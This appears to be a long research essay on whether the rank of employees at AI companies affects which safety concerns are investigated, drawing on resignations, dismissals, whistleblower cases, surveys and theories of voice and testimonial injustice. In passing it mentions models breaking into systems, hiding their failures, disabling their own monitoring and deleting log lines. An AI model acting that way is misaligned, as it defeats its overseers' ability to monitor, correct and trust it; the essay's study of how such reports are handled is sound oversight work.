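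Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race might in future skip steps in overseeing its models. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also didn't think private companies should decide alone whether to build such systems. He might still have left even if Anthropic had investigated every anomaly its staff reported.

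Several people senior to Coxon agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct about how seriously staff took the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Marks was giving his impression rather than a survey result, but it counts against the view that junior staff are worried and their bosses complacent.

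Senior staff may have their own reasons to keep quiet. Coxon wrote, in a passage quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. An executive has more to lose from a careless sentence than a new researcher does, because investors, customers and employees are listening.

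Neither company answered at first. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* found only one reply to Coxon, made later by an Anthropic spokesperson, who said that the company had long been open about AI's risks and benefits and was building models with strong safeguards. Coxon had not really disputed either point. Anthropic had come closer to his argument before he resigned, when it said that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

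### The reported rift in November

By November the argument had moved on to whether companies should release their newest models at all. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would choose profit.

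The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* retold this as a split between rank-and-file researchers and executives. Mills's own report is less clear-cut, since it includes Altman praising a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's alignment lead writing that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Mills's sources are anonymous and their job levels are unknown, so some of those complaining about executives may be senior themselves.

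An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security work. Both spokespeople conceded much of what the employees were worried about. The remaining disagreement is over how much to slow down, which more evidence about any one anomaly may not settle.

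### Employees who say they were punished

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who helped lead a team on AI ethics at Google, wanted to publish a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru's manager had approved the research before executives blocked it, according to AIWI, and Google then pushed Gebru out. Google said that the paper ignored relevant work and that Gebru had resigned. About 7,000 people signed a protest letter, members of Congress sent questions, and Google reorganized its work on AI ethics.

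Google and Gebru were therefore arguing about both the paper and how the company had treated her. Google could have been right about the paper and still have treated her badly, or wrong about the paper and treated her fairly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that Google has often presented its high-profile dismissals as security or academic disputes. Sometimes a dispute really is academic, so that description is weak evidence either way.

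OpenAI also discouraged critics by asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, cited by AIWI, more than 500 former employees were under such agreements. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put at risk about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said at the time that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, the threat alone could have kept people quiet.

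Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, which asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. Most of the signatories AIWI lists had already left their companies, but Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind.

The dismissals at OpenAI in the fall of 2026 are the hardest case to judge. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions, and each gave a different account of the reasons they had heard, according to NPR:

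| Employee | Role | What the employee says OpenAI told them |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI no longer trusted Balesni, who had talked too much to outside safety organizations |
| Korbak | Technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigators | The reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR; OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
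| Wang | Coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up | Wang had accessed an executive's email |

Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said the access to the executive's inbox dated from earlier work, and that the IT department had not removed it when asked. OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". METR declined to comment.

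The three had written to OpenAI's safety leaders, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said that it agreed, so the dispute is about the punishment and has little to do with the merits of their advice. It would help to know how OpenAI treated employees who broke the same policies but had never criticized the company. Wang's case would look much stronger if OpenAI had sent only a reminder to others who kept an old inbox permission, while the company's case would look much stronger if it had dismissed them too.

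Colleagues have to decide whether to speak up before anyone settles this. Wang wrote that those still at OpenAI would conclude that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups. That is more plausible because talking to METR was part of Korbak's job. An engineer who finds something odd in a transcript might reasonably wait to see what happens to Korbak before reporting it.

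### What the collected cases have in common

AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22 of them, 6 with names and 16 without. In all 6 named cases, the employee tried internal channels before going outside the company, and the company eventually changed something. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month at Google asking for an explanation of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, before resigning. Google later ended the project, which AIWI credits partly to Poulson's campaign.

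The changes were not always what the employees wanted, and the employees often suffered for speaking up. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000, and is still out of work. Three of the six have founded organizations that work on AI accountability. AIWI's collection may make speaking up look more effective than it is, because a warning that changes nothing is less likely to become well known.

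Only three of the six named cases (Gebru, Jones and Kokotajlo) come from work on the kind of AI model discussed here. The other three are Poulson, Krupski and Frances Haugen. Haugen disclosed documents about harm from Facebook's products. Only Jones's complaint began with a generative model producing something it shouldn't. The other five people objected mainly to policies, plans or the way their company treated people. This limits the evidence, because executives may handle a disagreement about strategy quite differently from a strange result in a log file.

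In the 16 anonymous cases, which reached journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, AIWI found that the internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. Six of the cases involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. In one, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. In another, OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages and email, to work out who could have leaked information to the press. Employees who hear about this may be less willing to trust an anonymous hotline.

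### Why so many of the speakers are senior

Leike led a team, Gebru helped lead one, and Robinson was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", had led its safeguards research. It would be odd for the best-known complaints to come from such senior or long-serving people if companies mainly ignored junior ones. Their accounts suggest that personal rank matters, but so do the standing of safety teams and disagreement about how fast to go.

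The public record is a poor sample of what happens inside a company. An employee whose manager quickly fixed the problem has no reason to resign or call a journalist. Senior people are also easier to quote, can more often afford to leave, and have names that editors recognize.

Press accounts from staff could hide the effect of rank, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 1,000 junior employees and 100 senior ones each raise a well-founded concern, and that managers wrongly dismiss 60% of the junior concerns and 30% of the senior ones. That leaves 600 junior employees and 30 senior ones with a grievance. If 1% of those juniors and 20% of those seniors go public, newspapers will carry six stories from each group. A reader would think that rank made no difference, although managers dismissed junior concerns twice as often. The prominence of senior speakers is therefore evidence that rank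 does not fully protect anyone, but it is very weak evidence of how juniors fare.

Public attention does not simply follow rank either. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's similar one had drawn 6.1 million and Sharma's about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since many Americans had turned against data centers by September 2026, and notes that a large audience does not make a claim more credible. Hubinger and Marks also backed Coxon within a day or so. A junior employee who raises a concern inside a company might gain just as much if two respected colleagues say they agree.

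### Concerns that changed a decision

The clearest recent example is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not met the company's safety standards, according to 650 KENI. By the time the public heard about the concern, a senior manager had adopted it. The researchers who first noticed the problem may have been junior, and if so, Jain's part of the company escalated their concern as it should have.

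Employees have also tried to gain influence by acting together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at the leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Nolan puts the number of signatories at more than 1,300 and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated their models' break-ins, partly in response to such concerns. The break-ins alone were a good reason to pause, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. On August 28, OpenAI began training a new model that it described as significantly more powerful than its best released model.

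## Surveys and interviews with people who build AI

Surveys and interviews can reach employees who have never resigned in public or talked to a journalist. Researchers have done several such studies since 2020, but most asked about fairness, privacy and other harms to society, and hardly any compared junior and senior staff.

### People whose job is to raise concerns

By 2020, technology companies were setting up teams to check whether their AI products treated people fairly. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who did this work, focusing on major companies that build or use AI. They asked how people saw their role, how the company's structure helped or hindered them, and what they would change. The most common complaints were that nobody was accountable, that people made trade-offs on poor information, and that decision-makers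 reacted only to outside pressure. Other companies' disclosures after the Hugging Face break-in suggest that the last complaint may still hold.

Rakova and colleagues took their early findings to a workshop at a machine learning conference. One remedy the participants proposed was to let people at several levels of a company veto a product, so that they could stop a launch even without a good reputation. Neither the interviews nor the workshop measured how much rank mattered.

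*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali and colleagues, is a qualitative study of AI ethics workers whose companies did not consistently put their ethics policies into practice. The workers had little formal authority, so they had to rely on personal influence and charisma to persuade colleagues who cared mainly about the product and its metrics. They also took on a lot of personal risk, which could be especially high for people from marginalized backgrounds.

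If concerns advance through personal influence, standing matters a great deal. Two ethics workers with the same evidence could get different results because one has known the head of product for six years. This is an inference, since Ali and colleagues did not compare matched concerns. It may also apply less well to an engineer who happens to find deleted log lines and wants someone to look at them, because ethics workers often ask for lasting changes in how the company works.

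David Widder and colleagues studied software engineers more broadly in *It's about power* (2023). They let participants decide what counted as an ethical concern, and heard about military uses, surveillance and manipulative advertising. People who acted on a concern often had to get past organizational barriers on their own initiative, and those with less financial security found it harder to get involved.

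### Did telling a superior change anything?

In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) asked 217 software practitioners whether they had told higher-level co-workers about ethical issues in their employer's software, and how often that had influenced the final product. The researchers recruited participants in August 2024 and January 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants earned about €11 an hour and had to pass attention checks, which included some basic technical questions. They came from more than 100 companies, and 37% were software developers. The others included data scientists, testers and project managers.

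Of the 217, 123 said their employer's software raised ethical issues, and these people answered the questions about speaking up:

| Question | Share answering "rarely" or "never" |
|---|---|
| Did you give your view to higher-level co-workers? | 19% |
| Were you able to intervene? | 25% |
| Did giving your view influence the final product? | 27% |

Most people spoke up at least some of the time, and most of them thought it sometimes made a difference. These answers are fairly encouraging, but 39% did not feel that the company valued their opinions on these issues.

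Olson and colleagues report that how often people's views influenced the product varied with their years of experience, but they report no such difference in how often people approached their superiors. This would fit a workplace where newcomers speak up as much as anyone but have less influence. The evidence for that is weak, though, because their test can show that experience groups differ without showing that influence grows with experience. Years of experience are also a poor measure of rank, since a tester with 15 years of experience may report to a manager with 4.

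In other results from the survey, women were more likely than men to take their views to higher-level co-workers, and Black respondents were more likely than white ones to say that their views had influenced the product. These results don't fit the expectation that low-status groups keep quiet. But the two largest groups in the sample were white men from richer countries and Black women from the Global South, so the survey can hardly separate the effects of race and gender from those of working in different countries.

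People who often approached their superiors also tended to say that it worked (a correlation of 0.585, where 1 is a perfect match). This may be because persistence works or because people keep talking to bosses who listen.

### What AI researchers worry about

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4,260 responses to what they think is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The team, at University College London, listed people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024. The stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5,318 people finished it, or about 5% of those invited.

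The questions covered AI's risks and benefits, who should be responsible for them, and what worried each researcher most. The most common worry was malicious use, at 11%. About 4% named keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, and 3% named existential risk. An engineer who reports that a model may be hiding its failures would therefore be raising a concern that few of these researchers named as their biggest. More of them may have worried about it, since the question allowed only one answer.

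O'Donovan and colleagues looked for differences by gender, sector and several attitudes, but they report none by career stage or named employer. Researchers in companies were more likely than other researchers to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). Researchers in different sectors gave similar answers to many other questions.

The survey is limited as evidence about rank because it included no question about whether anyone had raised a concern at work. It also provides little evidence about the leading AI companies, because 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organizations. The remaining 980 or so worked in industry or government, and probably only a small part of them worked at a company like OpenAI. Respondents also answered before every incident described above except the first departures from OpenAI.

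### Testimony from inside the leading companies

In 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report on AI and national security that the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone's staff had spoken to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes some of what these employees said in private. One thought their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another doubted that their company could contain the kind of AI it expected to build soon.

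According to Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, many of the AI company employees interviewed for its report expected to lose their say in future decisions if they went public. Only people with some influence can fear losing it, so this worry probably affects middle and senior staff most. It may help explain why some senior people express their fears only in private. But the report identified neither the employees nor their companies, and many of the 200 experts interviewed did not work at an AI company.

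AIWI, the whistleblower support group, has also interviewed current and former insiders. In its *Call on AI Companies*, which asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, the group writes that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences" more than outright dismissal for using the official channels. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the channels worked. Asking is especially awkward for new employees, because a question about the whistleblowing policy can sound like the start of a complaint.

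AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how senior they were. Employees who trust their company also have less reason to talk to a whistleblowing group. AIWI does, however, mention an "okay" impression of at least one company's system.

In a larger effort, AIWI developed a survey with Coventry University. It is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The core part takes about 5 minutes, and an optional extension takes another 10. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them, which channels exist and, most relevant here, how companies evaluate the concerns they receive. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not intend to compare or rank companies.

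AIWI has to keep employees anonymous while making sure that they are employees. It relies partly on where it recruits people and partly on small questions that only an insider could answer. It also checks for odd patterns in how people fill in the survey. AIWI's page promises "no metadata collection" but also says that AIWI monitors metadata on survey completion. The two statements may be compatible if the monitored metadata cannot identify anyone, but the apparent contradiction might discourage a nervous employee from taking part.

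All the questions are optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. This protects respondents but will make rank harder to study. On a safety team as small as xAI's was in 2025, anyone who gave their company, team and job level would have been easy to identify. Broad categories such as "under two years" and "manages other people" would be safer and still allow a comparison.

James-Hartree (2026), *“Prestige Tax”*, set out to study rank itself. The April 2026 call invited interns, junior researchers and people with less than five years at an AI safety organization to take a 4-minute survey. It told readers that rank is the strongest predictor of whether people speak up, so those who agree will be keener to take part. The survey also cannot show whether senior staff hold back just as often, because it covers only junior staff.

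Researchers at the leading companies will talk at length if the conversation is off the record. Qureshi's summary of a 2026 podcast describes a series of such interviews, in which researchers acknowledged the risks of AI and explained why they kept building it. An interviewer with similar access could also ask each researcher about the last odd thing they saw a model do, whom they told, and what happened next.

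### How to read the 82% figure

In October 2026 the technology press reported that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent about safety concerns. The figure came from a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. Marketing agencies often publish surveys to get into the news, which gives them a reason to prefer dramatic results, though the figure may still be right.

In *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), 82% of respondents said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. The question was broader than the title, which mentions only safety. An engineer who thought a sales demonstration exaggerated the product's accuracy and said nothing would count the same as one who said nothing after seeing a model disable its own monitoring.

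The figure also includes anyone who had ever kept quiet about a concern of this kind, and that share grows quickly with time. Suppose a worker has a 10% chance each month of keeping quiet about one, independently of other months. The chance of never doing so in 16 months is 0.9^16, or about 19%, so about 81% of such workers would have kept quiet at least once, even if they spoke up nearly all the time. Mousicos reports that 54% had kept quiet more than once, but that could include people who did so only twice in ten years.

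The result also depends on who answered. Neither the headline nor the summary at the top of Mousicos's article gives the number of respondents or how the agency found them. "AI workers" could mean people who train models at Anthropic or people who sell chatbots. If the agency posted an open link, people with a grievance were probably more likely to click on it. Suppose that half of all AI workers had kept quiet at some point, and that they were four and a half times as likely to respond as the other half. Then 4.5 / (4.5 + 1), or about 82%, of respondents would be people who had kept quiet, and a larger sample would not correct this.

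The 82% figure is similar to the 85% that Morrison and Milliken found in a small set of interviews in other industries. The questions differed, but 82% is no reason to think that AI companies are worse than ordinary workplaces.

Asked why they had kept quiet, 42% of respondents mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity. Those fears are plausible in a small industry that pays partly in shares. But some people may have kept quiet because they expected nothing to change, and the survey could detect that only if "nothing would have happened" was among the possible answers.

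### The missing study

None of these studies follows concerns of similar strength, raised by people of different rank, to see what became of them. That is the study the question needs. It could not rely on managers' impressions. In a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at companies that use AI, described in HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about it. The study would need records that someone made at the time:

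| Record | What researchers could do with it |
|---|---|
| The first message, unedited, with its evidence | Grade the concern as it stood that day |
| The person's job level, team, length of service and earlier reports | Compare ranks, and check whether a good track record explains the gap |
| Every version passed upward, with dates | Find where a summary lost an important fact |
| Each decision, its reason and the job level of whoever made it | Tell a rejected concern from one that lapsed |
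| Staff hours and computing time spent, and what they turned up | Tell a real investigation from a closed ticket |
| Planned release dates and recent accidents | Separate the effect of rank from that of a deadline |

Some of this may already exist. In its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI promises to document relevant reports to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning, and to track reported violations. A worry about a few log lines would probably not appear in either set of records. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and resolve, which would be welcome, but totals can't show whether rank mattered.

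Researchers would first remove names, teams and job levels from the original messages. To guard against hindsight bias, at least two experts would grade each concern on the strength of its evidence and the seriousness of the potential harm, without knowing what the company did or whether the concern proved right. The researchers could then check whether the company investigated senior people's concerns more often than other concerns with the same grade.

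Suppose a company investigates 60% of concerns from senior staff and 40% of equally strong concerns from junior staff. Researchers would need about 97 concerns from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. For a gap of 55% against 45%, they would need about 390 from each. One company might take years to collect that many from senior staff, so several companies may have to pool their records.

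Equal grades could also hide part of the effect. A senior researcher who sees something odd can often have a colleague rerun the test 200 times before reporting it, while a contractor may have one screenshot. The senior researcher's concern then gets a higher grade, and the company looks fair for investigating it first, even though the evidence was stronger because the researcher had more power. To detect this, the study would have to record what computing time and data each person could use before reporting.

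An experiment could answer more convincingly the narrower question of whether knowing who sent a report affects how it is triaged. The company would randomly select half of incoming reports and hide the sender's name and level from the people triaging them. If the gap between how junior and senior staff's reports were treated was smaller in that half, knowing who sent them must have contributed to the gap. Colleagues might still recognize a famous researcher from the subject or the writing style, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The company should exempt urgent reports, because the people handling them may need to call the sender at once.

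Neither approach would catch concerns that nobody voiced. For those, researchers would have to ask staff privately and soon after the event: "In the past month, did you see a model do something odd and not report it?" *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may hold back from outside reviewers because of confidentiality agreements, or because everyone gains when a model launches or the company's value rises. To get honest answers, it suggests anonymous surveys, credibly anonymous interviews, and a clear explanation from management of what staff may say.

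A company could also plant the same doctored transcript in the work of 50 junior and 50 senior employees, then record who reported it and how far each report got. Every report would rest on the same evidence, and the study would capture failures to report as well as how reports were handled. Staff might resent the trick unless the company had told them to expect such drills, much as companies warn employees that they will receive fake phishing emails. OpenAI has given safety drills a lower priority than continuously attacking its own systems and assessing how well its safeguards work.

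## Why rank might decide which concerns are investigated

Without records that follow individual concerns from the first message to the final decision, researchers have to rely on theory to decide what to look for. Sociologists, management researchers and philosophers have described several ways rank could affect who speaks up and who is believed. More than one of these could explain why a particular report was dismissed, but they imply different outcomes if someone else had sent it or another manager had received it.

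### Rank as a stand-in for ability

In 1954 Torrance studied three-man Air Force bomber crews whose tasks included making up a story about an ambiguous picture. Pilots influenced the story more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners, even though knowing how to fly a bomber doesn't obviously help with making up a story. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1965), in *Status Characteristics and Expectation States*, developed a theory to explain this and similar results.

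Status characteristics theory starts with two people who have to solve a problem together. Both want the right answer, but neither knows how good the other is at this kind of problem. If one is an officer and the other an enlisted man, rank may be the only difference they can see. If both believe that officers are generally more capable, they use rank to decide whose suggestions to follow. The officer then gets more chances to talk and takes them. The enlisted man makes fewer suggestions, thinks less of the ones he makes, and usually gives way when they disagree.

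In this theory, rank counts as a "diffuse status characteristic" if people value one level above another, associate each level with particular traits, and expect those at the higher level to perform better in general. Job levels in a company probably qualify. Berger and colleagues cite a study in which 50 executives thought themselves more alert, energetic and adaptable than first-line supervisors, and most of the supervisors saw much the same differences.

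People assume that rank bears on a task unless they already believe the two are unrelated or somebody shows that they are. Berger and colleagues call this the burden of proof. A dean and a first-year student playing basketball would be an exception, because everyone knows that being a dean doesn't make a person better at basketball. Berger and colleagues cite another study, in which students acted as a university committee after hearing that one member was a dean and another a freshman. After ten minutes, the "dean" had found the group more interested in their ideas and readier to agree than the "freshman" had. The two members didn't know about these labels, so their own confidence can't easily explain the difference.

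At an AI company, a principal researcher and a contractor might disagree about whether deleted log lines matter. If colleagues know only the contractor's job title, the theory predicts that they will lean toward the researcher, even if the researcher has never read an agent's transcript. This preference should weaken once they learn that the contractor has read thousands of transcripts and caught real problems before. Under the theory, people defer to rank precisely when they care about getting the answer right. The theory fits meetings better than triage, because someone who reads written reports alone isn't working out an answer with the sender and may have more time to look at the evidence.

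### Rules people learn before their first job

An engineer who is sure of a finding may still not report it. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) interviewed people at a large corporation and found them reluctant to raise even suggestions that would help the company. The researchers attributed this reluctance to implicit voice theories, taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate.

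They identified five such beliefs, and Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as “voice”* gives sample statements. The first is that whoever built a process will take offense if others want to change it. The second is that nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution. The third and fourth are that people shouldn't make the boss look bad in front of the boss's superiors or surprise the boss with criticism in front of the group. The fifth is that speaking up harms a person's career.

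The rule about data could be especially harmful at an AI company, because a tester who waits for solid data on a new kind of anomaly may wait until after the launch. The rules about the boss matter most when a manager has summarized an engineer's concern badly, because the engineer would have to correct the manager in front of others or go over the manager's head.

Knoll, Neves and colleagues explain where the rules may come from in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*. Detert and Edmondson proposed that people learn them from parents, teachers and coaches, long before they have a manager. People can usually state their rules if asked, but they don't notice the rules affecting what they do. Knoll and colleagues add that a workplace can reshape these rules. A newcomer watches how a manager takes a challenging remark, talks it over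 at lunch, and after enough such episodes stops thinking about it. In their data on 696 employees, members of the same team tended to share rules.

Learned rules about speaking up differ from ordinary fear. In a passage quoted by Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, Detert and Edmondson write that people sometimes feel no intense fear, and that speaking up just seems out of place. A promise of no retaliation might then do little for an engineer who was never worried about retaliation. The setting should matter more, so an engineer who says nothing in a launch meeting may tell the manager about the concern in the corridor afterward. The rules also apply to anyone who has a boss, so a head of alignment might hesitate to contradict the chief executive in front of the board. If learned rules are the main cause of silence, senior staff should keep quiet almost as often as junior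 staff when their own superiors are in the room.

### How a whole company can go quiet

Most of these ideas concern individual speakers, but in *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) looked among managers for the reason most of a workforce might keep quiet. Their shorter account for NYU Stern describes managers who fear criticism, especially from subordinates. People tend to judge criticism from below as less accurate, less legitimate and more threatening than criticism from above. Some managers also assume that employees are self-interested, that senior management knows best, and that disagreement is a sign of trouble.

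Managers who think this way keep decisions to themselves, rarely survey staff, and ask for advice mainly from people who already agree with them. Employees notice and discuss it with each other. If a colleague criticizes a plan and then misses a promotion, people say the criticism was the reason, whether or not it was. Eventually most people stop speaking up, and managers mistake their silence for agreement.

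The listener's low opinion of criticism from below would affect junior staff most, but the shared silence would affect nearly everyone. If Morrison and Milliken's theory is right, silence should therefore vary widely between companies, or between divisions of one company, and less between ranks within a division. In *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, a study based on 89 interviews at a multinational technology company, leaders from supervisors to senior managers all influenced whether people felt able to speak, so an engineer who trusts their own manager may still keep quiet because of a vice president they barely know.

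The theory only partly fits AI companies. Morrison and Milliken expect more silence where top managers have worked together for a long time, where the hierarchy has many levels, and where companies compete hard while their resources shrink. AI companies compete hard, but they have been growing fast. More than a thousand of their employees also signed a public letter in July 2026, which suggests that the workforce is not silent. Still, staff may speak freely about the dangers of AI in general but hesitate to say, two days before launch, that a particular team's model is hiding its errors.

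### The listener's own position

What happens to a concern may also depend on who receives it. In *The hierarchy of voice framework*, Pfrombeck, Levin and colleagues (2023) review research on employees speaking up and argue that the power and status of both speaker and listener affect every stage, from the decision to speak to the listener's reaction. A manager whose job is secure might welcome a warning that a less secure manager would take as an attack.

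*The Effects of Leader Power and Status on Subordinate Voice Behavior* (Yan, 2022) found that a leader's power discouraged subordinates from speaking up, while a leader's status encouraged them. Power had this effect mainly when the leader had little status. If this holds in AI companies, employees would be least likely to report a safety concern to a launch manager who can end careers but whose technical judgment nobody respects.

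Personal closeness also matters, and MacMillan and colleagues treat it as a separate influence from rank on who sends warnings. The security analyst Patrick Wardle had no rank at OpenAI when the Objective-See Foundation's bug report stalled, but he had friends there. A company that compared only job levels would miss the advantage of having such friends.

Pfrombeck and colleagues also broaden the definition of voice to include speaking up for selfish reasons, such as wanting to rise in the company. A manager can fairly ask whether a researcher who announces an alarming finding wants credit for it. The researcher may want credit and still be right about the model, but a manager who suspects this motive may take the finding less seriously.

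Speaking up can in turn change the speaker's standing. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025) gives an example in which a manager feels threatened and rejects a suggestion, and coworkers who see this think less of the person who made it. Coworkers' admiration can also raise a speaker's status. Suppose two new engineers report equally strong concerns, one to a patient manager and the other to a tired one. Six months later, the first may be known for good instincts and the second for making a fuss, and these reputations would affect how their next reports are received. The framework's distinctive prediction is that an early rejection lowers the chances of a person's later concerns being investigated, even if the rejection had nothing to do with the evidence. But the framework includes so many influences that almost any result could fit it, so it is more useful as a list of things to measure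 than as an explanation to test against the others.

### Believing someone less than the evidence warrants

Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, describes a wrong that a listener does to a speaker by believing them too little because of prejudice. She introduces it with a scene from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, in which Marge Sherwood suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie. Dickie's father replies that "there's female intuition, and then there are facts". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* points out that Marge does have a fact, since Ripley has the rings that Dickie told her he would never take off. An AI company could make the father's mistake if it filed a contractor's report under "impressions" and never opened the attached transcript.

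According to Fricker, a listener should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. Prejudice usually lowers that credibility a little, but not enough to make the listener reject something obviously true. A small drop is sometimes enough to make the listener reject a report they would otherwise have accepted. This is most likely with borderline reports, which make up much of what a triage team sees.

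Giving someone too little credibility is not in itself testimonial injustice, because the listener may have made an innocent mistake. In one of Fricker's examples, a philosopher looks up an academic on the web, takes him for a medical doctor and discounts his opinion on ethics, when he is an ethicist who works in a medical department. Even if the philosopher had searched carelessly, Fricker would call this a stupid mistake, not an injustice. Someone doing triage makes the same kind of mistake if they discount a tester's report because the staff directory still lists the tester in customer support. The report suffers as much as it would from prejudice, but correcting the directory would fix only the mistake.

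The most serious prejudices resist evidence. The encyclopedia describes Solomon, a boy from a small rural community who grows up believing that women are poor at abstract thinking. He meets no evidence against this at home, so he is wrong without being irrational. If he keeps the belief after studying alongside very capable women at university, he is prejudiced. A triage lead who thinks little of junior staff's reports, and has hardly ever investigated one, has met little evidence against that belief, like Solomon before university. But unlike Solomon, who did not choose where he grew up, the lead chooses which reports to open.

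Fricker's theory therefore predicts that people doing triage will underestimate how likely junior reports are to be right, and will keep doing so after seeing the results. A company could check both predictions. If the estimates matched the results, that would remove most of the reason to think that prejudice was keeping real problems out of the queue. People doing triage could still be wronging junior staff if Luzzi is right, in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)*, that a listener can wrong a speaker while giving them exactly the credibility they merit.

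A manager can also believe a report without investigating it. As Fricker observes, credibility is not generally scarce, so a manager can believe twelve people as easily as one. But investigators have limited time, so a manager who believes all twelve may still have to leave eight of their reports uninvestigated.

### The case for listening to rank

Companies promote people partly for good judgment. A researcher who has seen six models through training knows that most oddities come from a broken test or a formatting bug, and drops many false alarms before anyone else hears about them. If this makes senior staff's reports right more often, a person choosing which concerns to investigate loses useful information by ignoring rank.

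Philosophers who worry about unfair disbelief accept much of this. Fricker thinks listeners have to use stereotypes to judge speakers quickly, and that doing so can be proper if the stereotype is reliable. Patients trust a family doctor's diagnosis over a neighbor's without checking either person's record, and they are usually right to.

Triage staff also have to discount weak reports. Every false alarm uses hours that could have gone to a real problem, and colleagues will soon ignore the findings of a team that investigates everything. If senior reports really are right three times as often as others, treating all senders alike by choosing reports by lottery means missing more dangerous behavior, which harms users whatever the sender's job level.

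The stronger the evidence for a concern, the less this argument justifies deferring to rank. Suppose 30% of senior reports and 10% of junior ones turn out to be right, and each sender attaches a transcript that is 100 times as likely to exist if the problem is real as if it is not. The chance of a real problem rises to about 98% for the senior report and 92% for the junior one, so the difference in rank hardly matters. If each sends only a one-line message, the senior report is still three times as likely to be right.

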